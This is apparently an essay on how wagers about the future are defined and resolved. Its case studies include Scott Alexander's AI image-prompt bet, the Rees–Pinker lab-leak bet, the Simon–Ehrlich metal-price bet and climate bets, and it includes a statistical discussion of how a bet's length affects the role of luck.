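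To help Kumar, Kokotajlo's opponent listed some requirements for an AGI. It should, at least in theory, match or beat any human in virtually all relevant domains. It should turn vague instructions into tasks and carry them out, solve hard open problems in mathematics that resemble nothing in its data, hold up under adversarial questioning, and reason about causes and hypothetical cases at least as well as people do. The opponent called the list incomplete and a "moving goalpost" that Kumar would be free to change.

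The bettors deliberately left the decision to Kumar's judgement, which would be a serious fault in most bets. They thought people would recognise AGI more easily than they could define it, and that a list of requirements written in advance might omit what turned out to matter. Their criterion passes the clairvoyance test, because an observer who knows the whole future also knows what Kumar will decide. But the bettors have to forecast Kumar's standards as well as the progress of AI. A system might solve famous mathematical problems and still fall for trick questions, and two careful judges could disagree about whether it qualified. The terms include no substitute judge if Kumar becomes unavailable, though the parties promise to renegotiate in good faith if something unforeseen happens. The date is also ambiguous, since Americans would read it as 7 June and Europeans as 6 July.

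A bet that resolves on a data series still depends on this kind of judgement. The BEA's statisticians have to decide how to compare this year's prices with last year's when many of the products are new, and an AI boom would make that much harder. But they make these decisions for reasons unrelated to the bet, and both sides can study their methods before they bet.

### The bet on five pictures

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to make his bet concrete by listing exactly what an AI had to draw. In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 was impressive but bad at combining the parts of a scene as instructed, a skill called compositionality. If asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it was likely to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to solve most of these problems within months. A commenter called Vitor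 thought a true solution was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

Alexander's Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reproduces the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image generator, which Alexander would choose, five prompts. These asked for:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
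- a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat, painted in oils
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would produce ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was correct "in every particular". The loser would pay $100, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

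Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly. Readers objected strongly. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, offered to have his staff check the pictures.

Surge AI asked ten people to judge each image. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat, but only five accepted the best picture of the llama. The others doubted that the globe near the llama's rear was a bell or that it was attached to the animal. Nobody thought the figure with the basketball looked like a farmer or stood in a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Surge AI concluded that one prompt had clearly passed and that the bet should continue. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

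The results over three years depended heavily on who did the grading:

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Chen and Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander, looking back |
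| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Even a strict-sounding phrase like "in every particular" doesn't settle whether an orange basketball or a bell near a tail is close enough. The prompts were also ambiguous. Some of Surge AI's graders pointed out that in "a robot in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", the robot could be wearing the hat. The number of attempts mattered too. Alexander noted that another Google model, Parti, passed two prompts and got a third right in its eleventh image, one more than the terms allowed.

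Imagen refused to draw people, so Alexander replaced all the humans, including the farmer in that prompt, with robots. This made the farmer harder to judge, and he gave Imagen the benefit of the doubt. The claim was also early under the bet's terms, which called for a test on 1 June 2025 with the best model of that day and did not provide for a win before then.

The process confused even people who were following it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, identified Chen as the official judge, although the terms named Gwern. Surge AI reported the stake as $3,000, while Alexander said it was $100.

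By June 2025, GPT-4o had got all five prompts right on its first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. One detail still needed a ruling, and Gwern wrote, "I'm willing to call the ball 'red' because of the overall yellow tint". Alexander could have lost that prompt and still won easily, so the margin did more to settle the bet than its wording did.

Vitor conceded but complained, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, that Alexander had shifted the terms, claimed victory, retracted the claim and claimed victory again without consulting him. Alexander accepted the complaint and apologised, though he had written a little earlier that the two had agreed on the robots. Gwern was available to resolve a disagreement, but for three years Alexander argued with his readers and with Chen instead of with Vitor.

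### The bet on a biological disaster

Alexander and Vitor could look at the pictures they had bet on, but the 2017 bet between Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, and the psychologist Steven Pinker depended on a fact neither could find out. According to the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020*, Rees predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties. They had to occur within six months, and those six months had to begin by the end of 2020. Rees used "bioerror" to mean an event caused by carelessness that had the same effect as a terror attack. The stakes were $400, for charity.

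COVID-19 easily passed the threshold. The bettors had not specified whether "casualties" included people who fell ill and recovered, but deaths alone were enough. The science writer Matt Ridley counts 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. But Rees (2021) explains in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* that the bet excluded natural pandemics, and that Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. So Rees won if the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker won if it had passed naturally from animals to people.

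Rees and Pinker could not name the winner, as the clairvoyant observer could, because they did not know where the virus came from. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin and Pinker could have claimed the money, but the two men agreed at once to wait for better evidence. By June they thought the bet "may never be settled", partly because the Chinese authorities were withholding information.

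The rules of Long Bets allowed them to do this. If both bettors are alive and agree on who won, their agreement settles the bet. Otherwise, the Long Now Foundation decides. The rules don't allow partial wins, so the men could not divide the $400 according to the probability of a leak. Ridley reports that in 2022 they agreed on a replacement criterion, under which Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker explained in *Betting men* (2024) that they had borrowed the criterion and deadline from a Metaculus question to rescue their "too-vague-to-settle bet".

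The new criterion was precise, but it was very different from the original question. The list included China's agency and the World Health Organization (WHO), and Ridley thought neither would ever blame a Chinese laboratory. It also included Public Health England, which no longer existed. Most of the others had taken no position and had little reason to take one. By 2023 the FBI and the US Department of Energy both leaned towards a leak, but they are not health agencies and were not on the list. Rees could win only if two cautious organisations committed themselves in public, so Pinker would win if they stayed silent.

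By December 2024 both Rees and Pinker leaned towards a laboratory leak. Rees, who was likely to lose under the new criterion, told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker expected to win but put the probability of a leak at 0.6, and he wrote that winning would not settle the scientific question.

No agency on the list is known to have endorsed the lab-leak theory in the last weeks of 2024, so Pinker should have won under the amended terms. It is unclear whether Long Bets has formally recorded that result. The origin of COVID-19 is no clearer than before. ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19's Origin* (2025) summarises the final report of a WHO group that worked for more than three years. The group's chair said most of the data supported an animal origin, but the group never obtained the information it needed to assess a laboratory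 accident.

Alexander also bet on the same dispute in another way. In August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*, he revealed that he had won $250,000 from one or more anonymous supporters of the leak theory. They had bet that two years of new evidence would lead polls of superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) to favour a leak. The polls hardly moved. Alexander had kept the terms secret to avoid influencing the result, so this was not a public bet. He also admitted that he was betting at least as much on how rarely decisive evidence appears four to six years after an event, and how rarely people change their minds without it.

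Both replacements use other people's opinions in place of a fact we can't know. Superforecasters are probably better resolvers than health agencies, because they have to give a probability and are less afraid of diplomatic trouble. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes something similar for existential risk, where the outcome arrives too late or not at all. The proposal is to supplement ordinary accuracy scores by testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgements. These predictions can be scored on schedule, but the test rewards people as much for anticipating a shared mistake as for anticipating the truth.

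### How bets fail

Undefined terms are the easiest of these problems to prevent and probably the most common. Bettors usually agree about the clear cases and never discuss the borderline ones. In 2025, traders on the prediction market Polymarket bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July, but the market's rules did not define "suit". In late June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit.

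Polymarket leaves disputed cases to holders of the cryptocurrency UMA, who vote in proportion to the tokens they own. They ruled that Zelensky had not worn a suit. The rules did not stop voters from betting on the market they were judging, so when angry traders accused large holders of voting for their own profit, the accusation was plausible, whether or not it was fair. A dispute over Alexander's bet in January 2024 was milder because Chen had no stake in it. Prediction-market users had given a 62% chance that Chen would declare the bet won by the end of 2023. They insulted him when he passed only two of the five pictures, but nobody could accuse him of profiting from the decision.

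Resolvers can have a conflict of interest even when they have no money in the bet. Alexander chose the model and announced the results, and his reputation as a forecaster was at stake. The mathematician Daniel Litt went further by judging his own bet on AI. Kapor and Kurzweil both sit on their committee, but neither can outvote the other two members.

Partial fulfilment is harder to handle, because most large claims come true gradually. Alexander's terms required at least three pictures out of five to succeed. The growth bettors set a threshold of 15%. Kokotajlo's opponent set no threshold, so if a system meets most of the requirements by 2030, Kumar will have to decide how much the missing ones matter. Long Bets bans partial wins, arguing that an all-or-nothing result forces people to write clearer terms.

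Bettors can also write clear terms and still feel that the wrong side won. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote the bettor's oath, bet the commentator Mark Steyn $100 on whether a country would officially withdraw from the European Union by the start of 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but did not formally leave until 31 January 2020, so Caplan, who had bet against a withdrawal, won by a month. Steyn paid, but admitted that he had thought the bet was about public opinion. Caplan had already said that he foresaw obstacles that could delay or even derail any exit. If so, the deadline was part of his forecast and he deserved to win. But a reader reasonably asked whether he would have accepted the same bet with a deadline of 2021.

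Rees and Pinker had a different problem, which better definitions would not have solved. They could have defined a casualty and an event perfectly in 2017 and still not have known what happened in Wuhan. But they could have agreed on who would decide if the cause was in doubt, before either of them knew which side the choice would favour. Disputes about AI could easily run into the same difficulty. If a cyberattack shuts down a power grid, investigators may never establish whether an AI system acted on its own or a person directed it, and the company with the best evidence may prefer not to publish that evidence.

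### Precision and relevance

Bettors can avoid most of these failures by choosing a narrower event, but the narrower it is, the less its outcome may reveal about the question that prompted the bet. Suppose two people disagree about whether AI will transform the economy by 2033. They could bet on 15% growth. If such growth has a 50% chance of occurring with the transformation and a 10% chance without it, then its occurrence favours the claim of transformation by five to one. Or they could ask a judge whether AI has transformed the economy. If the judge has a 90% chance of being right in either case, a yes favours the claim by nine to one, so the vaguer bet is more informative. If the judge is right only 70% of the time, a yes favours it by only 2.3 to one, and the growth bet is more informative. A yes from the judge is as strong as evidence from the growth bet when the judge is right five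 times in six.

If growth stays below 15%, however, the result counts against the claim by only 1.8 to one on the same assumptions, because half of all transformations would also miss the threshold. Even the mediocre judge's "no" would be stronger evidence. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is common because people often set a demanding threshold to put a "yes" beyond dispute, which makes a "no" weak evidence.

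Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of current AI methods, made a related objection to the bet on five pictures. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he agreed that Alexander had won but denied that the result showed AI had mastered compositionality. He had thought the wager "a stupid bet" from the start. A company can train a model on any known set of prompts, and these had been public for three years. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other figures standing in order on a stage, and it failed four times in a row.

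If Marcus is right, publishing the exact test both narrowed the question and gave developers a target, so the bet's precision made it less relevant. Alexander answered that GPT-4o could also handle new prompts of about the same difficulty, which is good evidence against simple memorisation. He had already acknowledged that it failed a much longer prompt involving a fox, a newspaper, a basketball and a raven. He attributed this failure to something like limited working memory, while Marcus saw a basic flaw in the approach, and the bet's result was compatible with both explanations.

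Marcus himself predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This is much closer to the real disagreement, but before betting on it, the parties would have to agree on who may search for failures, for how long, and whether a bear with two heads instead of three is a failure of compositionality or of counting. They could ask a neutral person to write new prompts after the model's release, so that developers couldn't train on them. But then neither side would know exactly what it was betting on, and both would have to trust the person who wrote the prompts.

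## Whether the outcome tests the theory: the Simon–Ehrlich bet

Gary Marcus agreed that Scott Alexander had won the bet on five pictures but denied that the win meant what Alexander thought. The economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made a bet on metal prices that has caused a similar argument since 1990. The bet resolved clearly, since anyone could look up five prices and name the winner, and Ehrlich paid within a fortnight. But economists and ecologists still disagree about whether the result was good evidence for Simon's view of the world.

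### The challenge and the terms

Ehrlich, who taught at Stanford, became famous in 1968 for *The Population Bomb*, which warned that population growth was outrunning the supply of food and other resources. He also said he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon, who taught business at the University of Maryland, thought that shortages push people to find new supplies, and that a larger population would be better at finding them. He offered in *Social Science Quarterly* to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials outside government control "will not rise in the long run". His opponent could choose the materials and any date more than a year away.

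Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren accepted. According to Econlib, an online economics library, Ehrlich wrote that the lure of easy money "can be irresistible". The three chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, all of which had become more expensive between 1950 and 1975. Simon then cut the stake to $1,000, arguing that the principle mattered more than the amount. *Luck or Insight*, a HumanProgress re-analysis by Pooley and Tupy, reports that his opponents complained.

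On paper, the group bought $200 worth of each metal at September 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay it. The Independent Institute, a think tank, points out that these terms were lopsided. Simon could win at most the value of the basket, and only if all five metals became worthless, while his possible losses had no limit. A further clause cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. American troops were in Saudi Arabia by then, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but the fighting did not start until January 1991.

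The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. According to Econlib, tin fell by 72%, tungsten by 57%, chromium by 40%, copper by 18% and nickel by 3%. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. He enclosed no note, according to *The Bet*, SEJ's review of a history of the wager.

The size of the cheque is confusing, because Econlib's figures average 38% and HumanProgress puts the real fall in the basket at 36%, which would be only $360 on $1,000. The parties most likely settled in 1990 dollars. US consumer prices had risen by about 58%, so a basket that kept its real value would have cost about $1,580, and 36% of that is about $570. If so, the five metals together cost roughly $1,000 in both years before adjusting for inflation, and without that adjustment the bet would have been close to a draw.

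### The steps between scarcity and price

Connecticut Public (2014) gives a simple version of the reasoning behind the bet. Electronics, cars and buildings require these metals, so if Ehrlich was right, more people would mean shortages and higher prices. Simon agreed that shortages could raise prices for a while. But he expected people to respond by consuming less, looking for new deposits, inventing substitutes and recycling, which would eventually leave prices lower than before.

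To get from Ehrlich's theory to a rise in these five prices by 1990, all of the following have to hold:

1. Growing demand for raw materials outruns what discovery, substitution and recycling can add.
2. The resulting shortage affects these five metals in particular.
3. Buyers and sellers respond to the shortage by bidding up prices.
4. They do so within ten years.
5. Nothing unrelated to long-run scarcity pushes prices down by more.

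Simon's theory contradicted only the claim that demand would outrun supply. Ehrlich could be right about that and still lose the bet if any of the other claims was false.

Ehrlich later wrote that he and his colleagues had doubted the choice of metals from the start. They said at the time that they did not regard the five metals as critical indicators, and they worried more about soils, forests, groundwater and the variety of species. They took the bet because they expected to win and were tired of hearing that environmental scientists wouldn't back their words with money.

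It is harder to say whether prices respond early enough. Meadows (1991), an environmental scientist's newspaper column about the bet, reports the argument that prices have almost nothing to do with physical scarcity until a resource is nearly exhausted. Economists usually answer that mine owners expecting a shortage will hold back ore to sell later, which raises the price in advance. But owners may not foresee the shortage. If prices give no warning, Ehrlich's theory implied nothing about the 1990 prices he bet on.

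Many events unrelated to the theory also affected metal prices. The Iranian revolution had helped double the price of oil in 1979, which made metals expensive to mine and refine just as the bet began. A recession then reduced industrial demand, and oil became cheaper. Small changes in the dates also matter a great deal for some of the metals. Ehrlich noted that copper cost about 10% more in real terms in 1989 than in 1975, and both nickel and chromium would have shown a rise if the bet had ended a year early.

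Tin's price fell the most, and its history supports both sides. Prospectors found rich deposits in the Brazilian Amazon, and Brazil went from a marginal producer to supplying about a quarter of the world's tin. Packagers switched to aluminium and plastic. Simon had predicted both kinds of change. But an international agreement had also been propping up the price by keeping a quarter of annual production off the market. When its council ran out of money in October 1985, tin fell from $5.50 a pound to $2.50 in about five months. Simon had offered to bet on materials outside government control, so tin, whose price was supported by a treaty, arguably should not have been in the basket.

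### Running the bet again

One way to separate luck from insight is to check who would have won in other decades. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, did this with US Geological Survey prices from 1900 to 2008. For each starting year, they took a basket with equal dollar amounts of the five metals and compared its price with its inflation-adjusted price ten years later. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average return of 12.8%. He would also have won 59.5% of the 84 periods that lasted 25 years. The decade from 1980 to 1990 was one of his 15 worst, and 1998 to 2008 was his best.

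Kiel and colleagues' main point was that these figures make it hard to treat Simon's win as proof that scarcity is not a problem. But the figures are weak evidence for Ehrlich. Neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years, so the 99 periods contain only about ten separate decades, and a fair coin often lands heads six times in ten.

Emmett and Grabowski's *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats the bet as an investment. Simon was in effect selling Ehrlich's metals short, like a trader who sells borrowed assets and profits if they are cheaper when he has to buy them back. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), a blog post on the paper, reports that the two economists criticised both men's choices. They thought Simon should have insisted on as many materials as possible, since a broad basket follows the general trend he claimed to understand, while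 any five metals may depart from it by chance. Ehrlich could have chosen a better portfolio at the same level of risk, but a diversified one would still have lost money, saving him only a few hundred dollars.

This suggests that the five falling prices were not five separate confirmations of Simon's theory. Commodity prices were generally weak that decade, partly for shared reasons such as oil and the recession. Emmett and Grabowski also simulated many possible price histories, and Simon won only 37% of them.

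In *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025), Hannah Ritchie scored each metal separately in each decade since 1900 and found that Simon and Ehrlich would each have won about half the time. HumanProgress kept the basket of metals but divided its price by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers, to show how long someone had to work to buy it. On this measure Simon comes out ahead.

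| Re-analysis | Method | Bets Simon would win |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 99 ten-year periods, real price of the basket | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 84 periods of 25 years, real price of the basket | 40.5% |
| Emmett and Grabowski | simulated repeats of the bet | 37% |
| Our World in Data | each metal and decade separately, real prices | about half |
| HumanProgress | 110 ten-year periods, basket priced in hours of work | 54.2% |
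| HumanProgress | the same, leaving out 37 war years | 69.9% |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from arithmetic. Suppose a basket contains $200 each of two metals, and over ten years one doubles in price and the other halves. The basket is now worth $400 + $100 = $500, so Ehrlich wins $100. Over the next decade, both metals return to their original prices. If the bet is repeated with $200 of each at the start of that decade, Ehrlich wins another $100, although neither metal is more expensive than it was twenty years earlier. If each metal were scored separately, each man would win once on each. Prices that fluctuate without a trend therefore favour Ehrlich under the actual bet's rules, but favour neither man under Ritchie's.

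Pricing the metals in hours of work favours Simon for a different reason. Between 1900 and 2019 the cash price of the basket rose about 30-fold, but hourly pay rose about 236-fold. The price in hours therefore fell by 87%, or about 16% in a typical decade, mostly because workers became more productive at everything. This is a reasonable measure of whether ordinary people can afford metals, which was what Simon cared about. But Ehrlich bet on inflation-adjusted prices, and higher wages do not show that metals became more plentiful.

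The exclusion of war years is even more doubtful. HumanProgress counts the War on Terror as a war, so it excludes many of the periods that ended during the commodity boom of the 2000s, when Ehrlich would have done best. The contract did have a war clause, but the US was at war for most of those years without any obvious effect on the tin market.

All of these counts assume that prices measure scarcity. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich–Simon bet*, disagreed and thought both men had misunderstood the relationship. He argued that prices show how scarce one resource is relative to others, whereas Ehrlich was worried about absolute scarcity. If every raw material became twice as hard to extract, their relative prices might not change. If Lawn is right, Simon was lucky, but a win for Ehrlich would have proved just as little. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the bettors compared metal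 prices with consumer prices in general, which include haircuts and rents. A shortage of all raw materials should still make them more expensive relative to a haircut.

Physical measures would avoid the problem. Meadows lists the grade of ore mined, the capital needed to produce a ton of pure metal and the effort needed to find the next deposit, but notes that such figures were not readily available. Ritchie uses output instead. The world now produces about 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year as in 1900, and the real prices of the five metals are about where they started. These figures don't show how much is left, but they are hard to reconcile with a theory that growing demand soon exhausts supply. Ritchie concludes that the long-run record favours Simon and that the ten-year bet was a poor test of either man's view.

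Her data also show that Simon could have been completely right about the long run and still have had no better than an even chance of winning his challenge. He had said that costs would not rise in the long run, which would be true if prices had no upward trend. But a price that fluctuates around a flat trend is higher after ten years about half the time.

### The fifteen trends

Simon renewed his challenge after winning, this time for $20,000. In May 1995 he wrote in the San Francisco Chronicle that he would bet on "any trend pertaining to material human welfare". The Scientist's *Notebook* reports that Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider replied three days later and offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends they expected to get worse over ten years. They chose so many to prevent a fluke from deciding the result.

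Most of the trends compared 2004 with 1994. Five concerned the air: higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide, more nitrous oxide, more ozone near the ground and more sulphur dioxide from Asia. Four concerned the amount per person of fertile cropland, soil, rice and wheat, and, in developing countries, firewood. Ehrlich and Schneider also predicted less tropical forest, fewer species, a smaller ocean catch per person, more deaths from AIDS, falling sperm counts and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

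Simon refused. He compared himself to someone who predicts that athletes will perform better at the next Olympics than at the last, but whose opponents will bet only on the condition of the track, the weather or the officials. He wanted to bet on the performance itself, meaning how long people live, how healthy they are and how much food they have.

Simon had two other objections, which Bryan Caplan describes in *Truth Serum*. His theory was about free people in markets, so he did not want to bet on problems he thought governments had caused by interfering or by failing to protect property rights. He also expected some kinds of damage to worsen while a country industrialised and then lessen once its people were rich enough to pay for a cleaner environment.

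Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) calculated in *Care to Wager Again* that by 2004 Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the 15 bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With data up to about 2018, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three, again with three uncertain. Deaths from AIDS, for example, were higher in 2004 than in 1994 but later fell sharply.

Desrochers and colleagues then checked the measures Simon had said he would prefer. A baby born in 1994 could expect to live 66.1 years, compared with 68.7 years for one born in 2004 and 72.6 for one born in 2018. The food supply per person increased, as did fish consumption if farmed fish are included. Simon would have lost only on skin cancer, whose age-adjusted rate rose slightly. The researchers concluded that events had largely vindicated his optimism.

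That conclusion is too generous, because both sides had proposed bets they could win whichever theory was right. Cropland per person must fall if the population grows faster than farmers clear new land, even if everyone is eating better. People stop burning firewood as they get richer. Carbon dioxide was almost certain to rise, and Simon did not deny it. Likewise, Ehrlich could expect life expectancy to rise for another decade and still believe that humanity was using up the systems that kept it alive.

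Simon's refusal was not entirely fair either. In the same Chronicle essay he had claimed that every measure of "material and environmental welfare" had improved, and a warmer climate and dirtier air in Asia may be exceptions. Polluted air also harms people directly, so it is more than the condition of the track in Simon's analogy. Simon could answer that any serious harm would show up in death rates, but it might not do so within ten years.

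Caplan was impressed by how modest the 15 predictions were compared with Ehrlich's usual rhetoric, and took this as proof that the mere prospect of a bet makes people more reasonable. That prospect may have made Ehrlich more careful, but a bettor who wants to win also looks for safe predictions, and many of these were safe because they did not depend on the point in dispute.

### What the two sides concluded

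Ehrlich paid Simon but did not concede the argument. Meadows quotes him as saying that the bet "doesn't mean anything". Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says as he passes the tenth floor that things are going well so far. He still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually, but considered that a minor point. In a later account reproduced by Econlib (2008), he and his wife Anne called bets "a poor way to settle disputes about the human future". They said that the 1995 offer was partly meant to show the public that Simon would not back up his claims.

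The loser of a bet on the other side of environmental politics reacted much as Ehrlich did. In 1990 the NASA climatologist James Hansen bet the sceptic Hugh Ellsaesser $100 that at least one of the years 1990 to 1992 would be the warmest on record by three different measures. Hansen won within six months. Ellsaesser thought Hansen had "lucked out" and did not change his opinion. Meadows concluded that neither bet had changed any minds. Both losers had a plausible case for explaining away the result, since one hot year and one decade of metal prices are weak evidence.

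Simon's supporters drew much larger conclusions than the evidence allowed. Kiel and colleagues found the story of the bet in most environmental economics textbooks, and noted that some people treated it as proof that scarcity was unimportant. Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, wrote in 1995 that almost anyone who had bet as Simon did during the previous two centuries would have won (quoted in *Paul Ehrlich*, a page of quotations). Kiel and colleagues' figures contradict this claim for the twentieth century. Hanson had a stronger case when he complained about newspaper writers who demanded a bet on a more meaningful indicator but would not make one themselves.

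The historian Paul Sabin thinks the contest made both men worse. In *Betting the Future of the Planet* (2013), he describes how they made increasingly dramatic claims and refused to concede anything, while conservative commentators cited the bet as a reason to distrust warnings about climate change. He also points out that American air and water had become cleaner partly because people like Ehrlich had warned about pollution and governments had acted. Simon counted the improvement as evidence against such warnings.

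Simon lost a later bet. In 1996 he bet the forestry professor David South $1,000 that the real price of timber would fall over five years, and he paid the following year because he no longer expected to win. But his theory had always allowed for temporary price rises, so he could concede the bet without giving up the theory, much as Ehrlich had done with the metals bet.

There is some evidence that Ehrlich eventually changed his mind about markets. In 2011 he was still saying that people were on track to destroy their life-support systems and that society would collapse. After his death in March 2026, a friend of thirty years wrote in Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* that Ehrlich had admitted to knowing too little economics in 1980 to understand how markets drive down commodity prices. According to the friend, Ehrlich had come to believe that the real danger was the decline of public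 goods such as a stable climate, which nobody owns or sells and whose decline doesn't show up in prices. This is a friend's recollection in a tribute, and the Ehrlichs had maintained that metals were never their main concern. If the recollection is accurate, Ehrlich accepted Simon's account of how markets respond to shortages but kept his own view of where humanity was heading.

### When a criterion tests a theory

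A resolution criterion works if it lets the resolver name the winner, but the outcome tests a theory only if it is much more likely when that theory is true than when its rival is. The Simon–Ehrlich bet on metal prices identified the winner almost perfectly but tested the two men's theories badly.

Suppose, for illustration, that the basket had a 60% chance of becoming more expensive if Ehrlich was right and a 45% chance if Simon was right. A fall would then have a 40% chance under Ehrlich's theory and 55% under Simon's, so it would favour Simon by only about 1.4 to one. An observer who initially gave Simon's theory a 50% chance of being right should raise that to about 58% after a fall. The carbon dioxide bet would have been a worse test. If both theories make a rise practically certain, a rise should change nobody's mind, however reliable the measurements.

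A bet on oil came closer to a real test. In 2005 the investment banker Matthew Simmons, who believed that oil was running short, bet $5,000 with the journalist John Tierney and Simon's widow, Rita, that the price would more than triple from about $65 a barrel to an average above $200 in 2010. The average was $80. This was a better test because Simmons's opponents thought his prediction very unlikely and he had chosen the date himself. If a price above $200 had an 80% chance under his theory and a 5% chance under theirs, the result favours theirs by almost five to one. It counts against Simmons's forecast of an imminent crisis much more than against the idea that oil will run short one day.

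Caplan argues that a bet is persuasive because both sides agree to it, and that a loser who accepted the measure in advance looks ridiculous if he later disowns it. But Ehrlich agreed only to pay according to the five prices. He never agreed that they would show who was right about the planet, and by his own account he had said they would not. Similarly, Remmelt accepted company revenues as the measure of an AI crash, though he expected it to hit investment first.

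Bettors can check for this before they sign by each writing down how likely the event is if their own theory is true, and how likely it is if their opponent's is. Ehrlich and Schneider would have had to write nearly the same probability twice for carbon dioxide, and Simon would probably have had to do so for life expectancy over ten years.

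## How a bet's length affects its stakes, payment and meaning

Simon and Ehrlich waited ten years for a result that depended largely on chance. A longer bet would have reduced the role of chance, though surprisingly slowly. But money promised for a distant date loses value, and the person who promised it may die or refuse to pay.

### How slowly luck averages out

Suppose the logarithm of a price rises by *m* a year on average, and random shocks move it up or down by about *s* in a typical year. (Economists use logarithms here because they let percentage changes add up.) After *T* years the trend has contributed *mT*. The shocks partly cancel out, so their typical total is only *s*√*T*. If the shocks are independent and follow a bell curve, the person who was right about the direction of the trend wins with probability

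Φ(*m*√*T* / *s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With no trend at all, this is Φ(0), or 50%.

If a price has a trend of 1% a year and a volatility of 20%, which is plausible for a commodity, the person who is right about the trend wins a 10-year bet 56% of the time and a 100-year bet 69% of the time. To reach 95%, the bet would have to last more than a thousand years. If one theory predicts a 1% annual rise and its rival a 1% annual fall, a 10-year result favours the winner's theory by only 1.3 to one, and a 100-year result by only 2.2 to one.

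Because the formula contains the square root of the bet's length, making the trend ten times faster helps as much as making the bet a hundred times longer, and halving the volatility helps as much as quadrupling the length. With a trend of 10% a year, the side that is right has a 69% chance of winning after one year and 94% after ten.

In *The Most Important Bet in the World?*, Burns (2013) describes one bet of each kind, both against Steve Kurtz. Burns lost a three-year bet on the price of electricity, which he decided was too easily moved by regulation, taxes and fraud. He then won a ten-year bet that none of five measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy and youth literacy, would get worse. The welfare trends were much steadier than the price of electricity, though many environmental pessimists would also have expected some of those trends.

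In 2005 the British climate scientist James Annan bet the Russian solar physicists Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev $10,000 that 2012 to 2017 would be warmer on average than 1998 to 2003. Annan expected a steady warming trend, while they expected weaker solar activity to cool the Earth. Seven prominent sceptics had already refused to bet, according to E&E News' *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost*. One of them, Richard Lindzen of MIT, wanted odds of 50 to 1, which imply only a 2% chance of cooling.

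Annan won easily. Skepchick's *Global Warming Deniers Lose Bet and Won’t Pay Up* (2018) gives the averages as 0.54°C above the twentieth-century level in the earlier period and 0.78°C in the later one. The physicists had chosen the periods themselves and included 1998, an exceptionally hot year, in the first.

Comparing six-year averages made the result much more reliable. Unlike a price, the temperature tends to return to its trend after an unusual year, so the deviations don't accumulate. Suppose the trend is 0.017°C a year, as the two averages imply, and natural variation moves each year by about 0.1°C. Annan would then have had about a 95% chance of winning if the bet had compared single years 14 years apart, and more than 99.9% with the six-year averages. The true figure was probably a little lower, because neighbouring years are not fully independent.

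A longer bet also leaves time for a misleading early result to reverse. The Long Now Foundation's *How Warren Buffett Won His Multi-Million Dollar Long Bet* describes Buffett's bet with the firm Protégé Partners that a fund tracking the S&P 500 index would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years. In 2008, the first year, the index fund lost 37% and the hedge funds lost 23.9%. The index fund took the lead in the fifth year and finished with an annual return of 7.1%, against 2.2% for the hedge funds.

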